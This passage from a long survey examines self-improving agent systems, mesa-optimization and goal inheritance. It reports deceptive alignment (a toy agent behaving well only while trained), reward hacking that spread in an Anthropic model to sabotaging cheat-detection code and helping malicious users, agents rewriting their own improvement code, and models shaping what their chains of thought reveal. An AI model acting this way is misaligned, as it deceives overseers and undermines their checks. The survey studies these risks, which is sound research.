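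Bhutani and colleagues tested whether agents use the content of shared records or just benefit from a longer prompt. In MetaShare, agents receive records from other branches. Each record briefly describes a change to an agent's code and states how much the change raised or lowered the score. With these records, median accuracy on Polyglot over five runs was 45%. It fell to 38% when the researchers shuffled the failure records so that changes no longer matched their outcomes, and to 28% when they turned sharing off but kept the same number of proposals.

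A change of model again explains much of the difference. MetaShare includes an auditor that points out kinds of change the agents have neglected, and on Polyglot its advice led them to switch to another language model. The system reached 34% when it kept the original model throughout, so 11 of the 17 points gained over the version without sharing depended on the switch.

### Hyperagents and the editable improvement procedure

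In the DGM, agents cannot change the human-written step that turns a failed task into a proposal for improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a *task agent*, which solves problems, with a *meta agent*, which edits both the task agent and itself. The language model, the tasks and the scoring stay fixed, as does the method for choosing parents in the main experiments.

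Editing the improvement procedure brought no visible advantage in coding. The median Polyglot score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with 14.2% to 30.7% for the original DGM. Zhang and colleagues then tried two other problems at once, predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and writing reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on test tasks over five runs.

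| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM that people adapted to these problems | 0.590 | 0.348 |

On paper review, the score rose from 0.0 to 0.710. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and Zhang and colleagues say that part of the early improvement consisted of learning the format. Random guessing gets half of all accept-or-reject questions right, so only about 0.21 of the final score reflects skill beyond guessing. An agent's score can jump from zero to 0.5 or more once it gets the format right, much like the threshold effects that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo described.

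The same problem affects the reduced versions. A median of 0.0 may mean that most runs never produced usable answers. The confidence interval for the version without an archive runs from 0.0 to 0.560, so some of its runs probably did produce them. The hand-adapted DGM was not significantly worse than hyperagents on either problem.

### Measuring the ability to improve

To test whether hyperagents had become better at improving agents, Zhang and colleagues introduced a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k:

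imp@k = (test score of the best agent among k new ones) − (test score of the starting agent)

The meta agent being tested makes all k agents and may not change itself. The best of the k agents is chosen using a separate validation set. The test used k = 50 and a new problem, grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad questions.

| What came from earlier runs | imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
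| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Both parts of a hyperagent | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |
| Only its meta agent | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Only its task agent | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |

Almost all of the benefit therefore came from the meta agent. In earlier runs, hyperagents had written code to track scores across generations and had begun to keep notes. According to one note, generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but too harsh, generation 64 was better balanced, and a later version should combine the two. These notes are a written form of inheritance, which the agents added to their programs without being told to.

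This is also task generalization, since a skill learned on papers and robots helped with mathematics. But here too the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so much of the 0.630 may reflect whether the meta agent found and fixed that fault.

A longer experiment suggests that the advantage is mostly a head start. Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents edit themselves for 200 iterations on the grading problem. Those that began with a hyperagent from earlier runs reached a median of 0.640, and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The fixed meta agents had reached 0.630 after 50 iterations, so the extra iterations and the ability to self-edit added little. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

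In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), other researchers report an accidental leak of the answer key in both Hyperagents and the DGM. They fixed it for their own experiments, but it is unclear how much it affected the published scores. They also failed to get useful improvements from Hyperagents with three open models. One of these, DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken edits. Yan and colleagues got good results from a cheaper DeepSeek model in their own system, so a model's ability to keep such a loop going seems to depend on the program around it.

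### Repeated attempts as another explanation

These systems attempt the same tasks many times, which can raise scores even if the agents' programs do not improve. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They allowed each method five rounds and averaged the results over three models.

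| Method | Without access to the tests | With access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting program | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts, keeping the best | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated editing of the program | 67.4% | 69.7% |

Five plain attempts did better than editing the program. When Wang and colleagues evolved a program on some tasks and tested it on others, its average score on the others was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

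This experiment ran for only five rounds, compared with the DGM's 80 iterations, and its strong models already needed little more than a command line. Yan and colleagues found gains on tasks that were not used in the search, so evolved programs can be better in general. But a rising score on the search tasks is weak evidence of general improvement.

Editing was far more useful in unfamiliar games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out the rules by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 points with a fixed program, 59.3 when it could keep notes, and 77.5 when it could also write new skills and tools. Each agent adapted its program to a single game, so the gains came from learning within a lifetime, not from inheritance between learners.

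*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) isolates the value of inherited code. A language model wrote programs for embodied agents, and the researchers tested these programs on 45 hidden layouts. In each round, the model either wrote a new program from scratch or revised the previous one. Revising with feedback from earlier tests solved 10.2 more layouts per round than starting from scratch, and revising without that feedback solved 8.7 more, so most of the advantage came from inheriting the previous version. Selection explains part of this advantage, because the inherited version, unlike a new draft, had already beaten a competitor.

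### Whether the gains compound

Most of the evidence shows gains shrinking from round to round, whereas they should tend to grow if better agents made better improvers. *CoEvoBench* (2026) examined 28 runs in which language models improved an agent system over several rounds. In 25 of them, the first rise was the largest. Among the changes that led to the best GEA agent on SWE-bench, the first four brought gains of 10, 10, 22 and 10 points, and the last three brought 1, 5 and 2. When Yan and colleagues ran GEA for 20 generations on Polyglot, it found its best agent in generation 13.

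Sharing mainly sped up MetaShare's search. MetaShare found its best agent in 1.7 to 2.9 times fewer iterations than Hyperagents, but its final scores were often only slightly higher, with overlapping confidence intervals. It also used more tokens on two of the three problems for which Bhutani and colleagues counted them.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tests for compounding more directly, with what it calls an *ignition test*. The researchers took an agent produced by 50 rounds of self-improvement and gave it the job of improving agents, which a human-designed agent had done until then. They compared the two by running each three times for 50 steps from the same starting point. The improved agent was not obviously worse at the job, but three runs were too few to tell whether it was better.

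These curves could level off because the easiest improvements may come first, the benchmarks have a maximum score, and the language model never changes. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a frozen model guarantees an eventual ceiling but not steady progress towards it. A new tool can make further changes possible, so a burst of improvement can follow a quiet period. Adding agents and picking the best answer reaches the ceiling of the best single agent sooner but does not raise it. The paper proposes an experiment to test this argument but does not run it.

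Retraining the model would raise or remove that ceiling. Zhang and colleagues designed the DGM with this in mind, since an agent that can edit any code could also edit the script that trains its language model. They left retraining for future work because of the computing power it would take.

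## Whether a learned learner acquires its own goal

The results so far concern how well learners perform. In Soares's sharp left turn, a system's goals also stop matching its developers' aims as its abilities grow. For a bilevel setup, this would mean that the outer loop produces an inner learner with its own goal. Training would have to create a learning algorithm inside the model, that algorithm would have to search for ways to achieve something, and what it searches for would have to differ from what training rewarded. People often treat these three claims as one under the name "mesa-optimization", but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

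### When training favours a model that searches

Optimization can produce a thing that doesn't optimize anything itself. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which holds water because a person searched for a good design. In 2019 they thought most neural networks were similar, in that training did nearly all the optimizing and produced a set of well-tuned rules of thumb.

Their main reason to expect something else in future is that tasks are becoming more varied. Suppose a model will meet N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of candidates. It can use them to tune a response to each situation, or to build a model that does x bits of search whenever it runs. If building such a model costs f(x), the optimization that each situation receives is

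(P − f(x))/N + x

The tuning is divided among all N situations, while the search always applies to the current one. As an invented example of how the balance shifts, let P = 10,000 and f(x) = x².

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Bits from tuning | Bits from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 5 |
| 50 | 25 | 187.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

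The shift is gradual here, but it becomes abrupt if search needs a fixed number of bits before it works at all. If it needs an extra 2,500 bits, search is not worthwhile until N reaches 100, when the best x jumps from 0 to 50. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that search has a fixed requirement like this, because much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves the score, and gradient descent has trouble reaching anything that doesn't improve the score along the way. Such a requirement is another possible source of sudden change, and it doesn't depend on inheritance.

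A preference for simple models also makes learned search more likely, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than every turn of one long maze. Memory helps too, since a model can use it to store intermediate results. A limit on running time makes learned search less likely. So does building in a planner, because the model can then plan without developing its own.

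### Why the objective may differ

Training scores what a model does and never looks at the objective it uses. In symbols, the base optimizer picks the weights

θ* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The base objective is the one that training rewards, and the mesa-objective is the learned model's own. Any mesa-objective that leads to the same behaviour in training gets the same score. Hubinger and colleagues call a model *pseudo-aligned* if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

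"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates this with cleaning robots. One robot values sweeping dusty floors, which keeps the floors clean until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another values having dust in its vacuum cleaner and might vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. A third wants as little matter as possible to exist, and cleans only because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It would stop if it learned otherwise, so a system like this that suddenly inherited a great deal of knowledge could change its behaviour without any change in its goal.

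Training might also favor a substitute goal. A model that values something easy to observe does not have to work out, each time it runs, how its actions affect the real objective. There are usually many such substitutes, and some will be simpler than the real objective. Training environments in which the two conflict can remove this advantage, but a person or a search has to find the conflict first.

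### What deceptive alignment adds

A pseudo-aligned model might do well in training because its goal happens to agree with the base objective there. In *deceptive alignment*, it does well because it understands that it is in training. According to Hubinger and colleagues, this requires the model to care about what happens after its weights next change, know roughly what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end.

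In their example, an agent crosses a small grid five times. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B as often as possible. Only the first two runs are training, and if the agent goes to B in either, training changes it to always go to A afterwards. The agent therefore reaches B only once if it goes there on the first run, but three times if it goes to A during training and to B afterwards. Even an agent that cannot tell which run it is in does best by choosing randomly, going to B somewhat more than half the time.

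More training does not reliably correct such an agent, because it already behaves as training requires and its goal no longer affects its score. Much depends on whether the agent comes to understand the base objective before training has changed its goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that memory carried between episodes could make this more likely, since the agent could build on its earlier thinking faster than the weight updates corrected it. A chain of learners that leave notes for their successors has this kind of memory, which is the most direct connection between inheritance and misaligned goals. Such a chain may also reward planning beyond a single lifetime.

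On the other hand, watching for a chance to defect costs computation that an honestly aligned model could spend on its task. The argument was openly speculative, and in 2019 nobody had observed such a system. (Some of today's models do reason about their own training, which is a different thing from having a hidden goal.)

### Learning algorithms inside transformers

The claim that training creates learning algorithms has the best support. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of vectors. In the simplest sequences, each vector is a fixed matrix W times the one before it, plus noise. Every sequence has a new random W, so the network has to work it out from the sequence itself. A natural way is to look for the matrix Φ that minimizes

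L(Φ) = ½ × sum over earlier steps of ‖s(t+1) − Φs(t)‖²

After training, a network with one simplified attention layer did almost exactly one step of gradient descent on L. It can do this because the prediction after one gradient step from Φ = 0 is a weighted sum of the vectors seen so far, which an attention layer can compute. Each vector gets more weight if the one before it resembles the current vector.

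In the sequence 1, 2, 4, W is 2 and the next number should be 8. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction is 4 after one gradient step, 6 after two and 7 after three. Deeper networks likewise came closer to the right answer. Standard transformers with three and seven layers were compared with three and seven steps of a related algorithm, which also rescales its inputs to speed up the descent. As the sequences got longer, the transformers' errors fell almost exactly as the algorithm's did.

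von Oswald and colleagues call the learned algorithm a mesa-optimizer to stress that it came from training. The name does not imply a misaligned goal. What the algorithm minimizes is prediction error on the sequence in front of it, which is nearly what training minimizes too. They describe their system as a toy model and say that more work is needed outside such controlled settings.

Even so, a small mismatch appeared when a trained network was given a different task. The new sequences alternated between inputs and outputs, and the network had to learn how the outputs depend on the inputs. In training it had learned to pair every item with the next one, so it also paired each output with the following, unrelated input. With n examples, its internal objective contained n − 1 meaningless pairs, which made its predictions less accurate. Adding a specially trained separator between examples largely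 fixed this. As in pseudo-alignment, the internal objective fitted the training data but was slightly wrong elsewhere, although here the only result was a less accurate prediction.

Researchers still dispute which algorithm such networks learn. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) found that trained transformers behaved much like gradient descent even on kinds of input absent from training, though the match was worse for deeper networks. Transformers were less robust in several later tests. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer did poorly when the target values came from a new distribution, a change that should barely affect gradient descent. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, 2025) found that networks with near-perfect predictions on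 familiar polynomials failed sharply on unfamiliar ones, partly because the final layers cap how large an output can be.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes similar failures in work by Hill and colleagues, who found behaviour more consistent with memorizing features of the training data than with running a general algorithm. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that a very small transformer sometimes relied mainly on a formula that gives the answer directly, which would be a learned algorithm that doesn't search.

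The gap is wider for real language models. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out that the supporting experiments mostly trained networks specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models acquire the ability from ordinary text. Some of the theory also relies on hand-built weights in which certain matrices are more than 99.99% zeros, and the weights of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, look nothing like that. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, but a language model's answers can depend heavily on the order of the examples in its prompt. Shen and colleagues found that in-context learning and gradient descent changed LLaMA-7B's outputs differently, and they regard the equivalence of the two as an open hypothesis.

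Networks do learn to learn, often abruptly, but this does not show that a language model contains a general optimizer, let alone one with aims that extend beyond its input.

### Planning inside a game-playing network

The best evidence of learned search comes from DRC, a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. DRC learns by reinforcement learning alone, without being given a planning procedure or a model of the game. It carries a memory from move to move and runs its layers three times before each move.

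In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether this network forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. They trained simple classifiers on its activations to predict the direction from which the player would next enter each square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

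Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans affected behavior by changing them. In levels with a short and a long route, they altered the activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as used. When they changed the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. When the choice was a route for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

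The plans also improved when the network had to wait five moves before acting, which gave it more time to compute. Across snapshots from the first fifth of training, the network's ability to solve extra levels with this added time developed along with the plans. The snapshots don't establish how suddenly either appeared.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the mechanism in the weights of a similar network. They found groups of activations, which they call path channels, that each represent a direction of movement. The weights between them extend a route one square at a time, with a bias toward continuing straight ahead. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps so that another route can replace it. When routes conflict, the more strongly active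 one suppresses the other.

Removing the stored content of the 59 path channels caused a 57.6% drop in the share of levels solved. Removing it from a random 37 of them caused a 41.3% drop, while removing it from the 37 other channels caused a drop of only 10.5%. The network had trained on 10×10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4. This would be hard to explain if the network had merely memorized good moves. They also found path channels and route-extending weights in four other networks trained separately.

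This fits the 2019 prediction fairly well, since Sokoban has a huge variety of levels and the network has a memory. It is less clear that the network meets the full definition of a mesa-optimizer, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The network marks where the targets are and builds routes back from them, but neither study found a separate component that scores whole plans. They also found no divergent goal, since the plans led to solved levels, which training rewarded. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

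### Behaviour aimed at the wrong goal

A network that competently pursues the wrong goal shows *goal misgeneralization*. The standard experiments are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022). In the best known, the researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in the platform game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made this much less common.

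Another of their agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it generally went for the gem. The result resembles Hubinger and colleagues' toy example with red doors, and it confirms that skills can carry over to a new setting when the intended goal does not. But Langosco and colleagues observed only behaviour, and the CoinRun agent could have learned to keep moving right without representing any goal. So the experiments support the claim about divergent goals only in a weak sense, where "goal" means a description of what the agent does.

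More recent experiments with language models found a broader failure. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class, even though the code was the same.

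Anthropic found a similar spread in training closer to its normal practice. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, such as by making a test program exit early so that it appeared to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments in which such cheats worked. When the model learned to cheat, its scores on tests of other misbehaviour rose sharply. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage research code meant to detect cheating.

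Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The most striking improvement came from telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared.

This is stronger evidence than CoinRun that training can change something general about a model's aims. The rise was sudden and happened within a single model's training, without inheritance from another learner. But the experiment doesn't fit the 2019 account neatly, because the training reward favoured cheating and so failed to express what the developers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues call this an *outer* alignment problem, and use *inner* alignment for a mismatch between the reward and the mesa-objective. The developers had not rewarded the spread from cheating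 to sabotage, which seems to have depended on how the model interpreted its cheating. The model may have acquired a lasting goal, or it may have learned to act like the sort of character that cheats. The behavioural tests don't clearly separate these explanations.

### How an outer loop can undo short-sightedness

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether an outer loop can change what a learner in effect pursues. A news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The paper calls the second *auto-induced distributional shift*, because the algorithm changes the distribution of its own future inputs. A learner that optimizes only its current score should have no reason to do this. The incentive exists but is *hidden* from the learner.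 The experiments test whether adding an outer loop, population-based training (PBT), reveals it.

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, with squared error as its loss. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected error at the current step. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one removes the randomness from the other at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now but reduces the error later.

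The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward and subtracts a full point from the next round's. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The agent's learning rule counts only the current reward, so the agent should defect. Defecting is the desired result in this test, because cooperation means the agent is shaping its own future circumstances.

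Without an outer loop, the learners almost never took the long-term option in either test. With population-based training (PBT) as the outer loop, they often did, especially in large populations and when copying was frequent. The reward and the inner learning rule were the same in both cases. PBT compared the learners by their score at the last step of each interval, and learners that had prepared good conditions for themselves tended to win.

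Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms and ran a control for each. The first is that an outer loop can look further ahead. When they replaced PBT with an outer loop that maximized the total reward over several steps, agents cooperated, but only if the interval was longer than one step. PBT produced some cooperation even with an interval of one step, which the first mechanism can't explain. The likely cause there is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so cooperators tend to be found in good conditions and look more successful than they are.

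To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. Ten of 30 runs settled into mostly cooperating, but this required a special starting point, without which the agent always learned to defect.

The proposed remedy is *context swapping*, in which several learners train in separate instances of the environment and move to a different instance at every step. If a learner improves its environment, the next learner to enter it gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage when PBT compares them. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with copying at every step, in which agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

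The last experiment simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. A small network learned to predict clicks, and PBT compared 20 such networks by accuracy every ten steps. Over 20 trials, PBT raised accuracy faster, but the user base also changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. Networks under PBT caused less change than the others when their accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was higher.

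Context swapping failed in this simulation. The copies of the environment drifted apart, so a network that suited one user base could be wrong for the next. Swapping made learning harder when PBT was not used and hardly affected the drift when it was. The simulation is very crude, and its results hold only when the user base changes faster than individual interests do.

PBT had no settings to tune in the recommender experiment, so it only copied the weights of accurate networks over those of inaccurate ones. The additional drift therefore came from selection and inheritance. None of these learners plans, and the prisoner's dilemma agent has a single adjustable number, so it can't contain a mesa-optimizer. A system can act as if it had long-term aims because an outer loop has selected the behaviour that serves them. This reverses the usual worry about mesa-optimization, because the inner learner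 was built with a narrow objective and the outer loop's wider one overrode it. The result may matter more than the question of inner search to anyone who relies on short-sighted learners as a safety measure.

### Whether goals are inherited along with skills

Copying a network's weights copies any goals it has, along with its skills. Distillation can also pass on an unwanted trait along with a skill, even when the training data is chosen carefully to prevent this. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on these numbers, then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%.

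The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The teacher was a model that had become broadly misaligned, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers to about one in ten open-ended questions, while models trained on numbers from ordinary teachers almost never did.

The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If two networks share their starting weights and the teacher has moved a small distance from them, then a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, can't move the student away from the teacher in its other behaviour. With different starting weights, training on the same numbers has no particular tendency to pass on the trait. The trait also did not pass when a model read the numbers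 in its input instead of being trained on them.

How a model learns from its predecessor therefore matters for its goals as well as its skills. An agent that starts from new random weights and learns from its predecessor's actions, as in DeepMind's generational training, should not inherit goals by this hidden route, though it can still copy visible bad habits. The risk is higher when a company trains a new model on the outputs of an earlier version with the same base. However, a preference for owls is far simpler than a plan to deceive, and the experiments don't show that a complicated goal would be passed on in the same way.

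### Human values as evidence

Hubinger and colleagues use people as an example of mesa-optimizers with the wrong objective. People value things that are easier to observe, such as food, company and avoiding pain, rather than the spread of their genes. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Early humans also had no way to learn that genes exist, so evolution would have had to build the concept in. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

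Pope objects that modern humans are a new training run in a different environment. Nobody alive today was trained in our ancestors' world. Each brain starts learning afresh and goes on learning from its own rewards throughout life. The usual version of the analogy instead treats the ancestral world as the training environment and the modern world as deployment, where a trained system meets new conditions and goes wrong. On Pope's view, a different training run will unsurprisingly produce different behaviour, so human use of contraception is little evidence of how far a finished AI model would stray from its training.

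The counterargument is that this only moves the mismatch. Genes still supply most of the rewards a brain learns from, and evolution selected those rewards because they once led to descendants, though they now lead to fewer. Some drives are also abstract enough to produce new behaviour when circumstances change. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are very old, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently. A system could likewise keep the drives it had in training and act differently once it knew more or could do more.

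Pope's supporters can reply that evolution offered no way to specify a goal directly, whereas AI developers can train a system on one explicit goal from the start. Their opponents answer that any training process selects equally for every goal that would have produced the same behaviour, however clear the developers are about the goal they intend. Both points have some force, and neither side has refuted the other.

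The human case shows that an outer loop can produce capable learners that do not adopt its criterion as their goal. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens or how large the mismatch will be. Most people still want children, and birth rates have been low for only a few generations.

Pope's distinction is most reassuring about ordinary models whose weights stay fixed after training, because they have no close parallel in human history. It is less reassuring about meta-trained agents, the systems that most resemble evolution. When such an agent enters a new environment, it too begins a new lifetime, learning under rules that an outer loop selected elsewhere.

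## Which parts of today's AI training have this structure

Several current ways of training and using language models run one learning process inside another, but only some let the inner learners pass on what they learned. Pope's three conditions are one test of how closely each method resembles human evolution. The conditions are a deliberately built inner optimizer with no human values in its objective, billions of times more optimization in the inner process than in the outer one, and no supervision of the inner run. What the inner learners can inherit is a separate test, and the two tests can give different results.

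| Practice | Outer loop | Inner learner | What inner learners pass on | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Gradient descent on text | The model reading one text | Nothing, except through the shared weights | About a third inner |
| Reinforcement learning over long chains of thought | Gradient descent on rewards | The model working on one problem | Nothing, except through the shared weights | About a quarter inner |
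| Meta-reinforcement learning for agents | The same, over several attempts | The agent across all its attempts at a task | The same, though notes pass between attempts | Similar |
| Weight updates in use | Training that makes the updates useful | The model changing its own weights | Nothing if the weights reset, everything if they don't | Varies |
| Agents with memory | Selection by people or a program, if any | An agent on one task | Notes, code and skills | Nearly all inner |
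| Training on earlier models' outputs | The company's choice of teacher and data | A new model during its training run | Demonstrations and distilled outputs | Mostly inner |
| AI-run AI research | The company's succession of models | Agents that run experiments | Code, data, methods and results | Mostly inner |

### Pretraining and the succession of models

*Pretraining* teaches a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The inner learner is the model as it reads one text. It picks up names and patterns that help it predict the rest, and loses them when the text ends. For a model with N weights, each token takes roughly 2N operations to predict and another 4N to work out how to change the weights, so the inner run uses about a third of the compute.

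None of Pope's conditions holds here. Developers did not set out to build this inner learner, the text is full of human values, and training scores every prediction. There are also far fewer inner updates per outer update than in evolution. Even if we generously count every token as an inner update, an 8,000-token text gives 8,000 inner updates for each outer one, compared with Pope's figure of about 1.26 billion for a human generation.

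One can also treat a whole training run as a lifetime, with the company as the outer loop. A new model often starts from random weights, but its developers already have the data and methods behind earlier models. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimated how much each contributed by training small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

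On a logarithmic scale, data therefore supplied about two-thirds of the gain. But the largest runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth as many as a 10^26 run, and the benchmarks were fairly easy. Some recipes help only at large scale, so the experiment may understate their contribution. Either way, the inheritance was gradual, because each year's researchers started from the previous year's text and code.

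### Reinforcement learning over long chains of thought

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. The model writes a chain of thought, a program checks the answer, and gradient descent makes the tokens of the more successful chains more likely. Each chain is one lifetime of the inner learner, in which the model can try an approach and switch to another if it fails. For a model with N parameters, writing a chain takes about 2N operations per token and learning from it takes about 6N, if training uses each chain once. The inner run therefore uses about a quarter of the operations, but it may take most of the time because models write one token at a time.

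Training keeps little of what the model finds out in a chain. If a share p of chains succeed, a pass-or-fail verdict carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when half the chains succeed and 0.47 when a tenth do, whether a chain has 100 tokens or 100,000. The update also treats every step of a chain alike, so a sound observation in a failed chain becomes less likely along with the mistake that followed it. This is wasted learning in Pope's sense. Much of it concerns a single problem, however, and would be of no use anywhere else.

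Training does keep a better way of reasoning, and this matters a great deal. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that a model's pretraining loss doesn't depend on its later reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures from his essay. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's combined capability index and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137. In the accumulation model, reinforcement learning of this kind raises L, what a learner can do on its own, and leaves r at zero.

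Pope's first condition partly holds. Developers deliberately train the model to search for answers, and a reward for a correct proof contains nothing about human values. However, the model has already learned a good deal about those values from text. The second condition fails because a chain of 100,000 tokens gives less than a ten-thousandth of Pope's figure.

It is harder to say whether the inner run goes unsupervised. A reward based only on the answer doesn't depend on how the model reached it, but people and monitoring programs can read the chain of thought. That check may be getting weaker. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found the chains of GPT-6 Astra somewhat less readable, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what appeared in its chain when asked to.

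### Training agents to learn across attempts

Meta-reinforcement learning makes the lifetime longer. An agent tries a task several times and can write down what went wrong after each attempt, and training judges the whole series. This is the RL² method with written notes in place of a hidden state. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. Each attempt i gets credit for later rewards as well as its own:

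G(i) = R(i) + γR(i+1) + γ²R(i+2) + …

R is the reward for one attempt, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later attempts count. Suppose an agent spends its first attempt looking around and scores 0, then scores 1 on its second. With γ = 0.6, the first attempt is credited with 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give that attempt no credit, and the agent would learn not to look around.

The notes stay within one lifetime, because the outer loop evaluates all the attempts together and the next task starts without notes. But this training still teaches a model to write and use helpful notes. In the experiments of Belew and of Cook and colleagues, inheritance did little for learners that couldn't use what they inherited. A developer who trains agents this way and later lets them keep their notes between tasks may therefore see a larger gain than one who adds memory to an agent without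 this training.

Under Pope's conditions, a series of attempts is nearly the same as a single chain. The developer deliberately builds the learner and rewards success at the task. The series is still far too short to meet the second condition, and an outcome reward leaves the notes themselves unscored.

### Models that change their weights in use

Most language models have fixed weights once people start using them. Several research systems can still change their weights during use, and of the practices discussed here, they come closest to a change that would enable inheritance.

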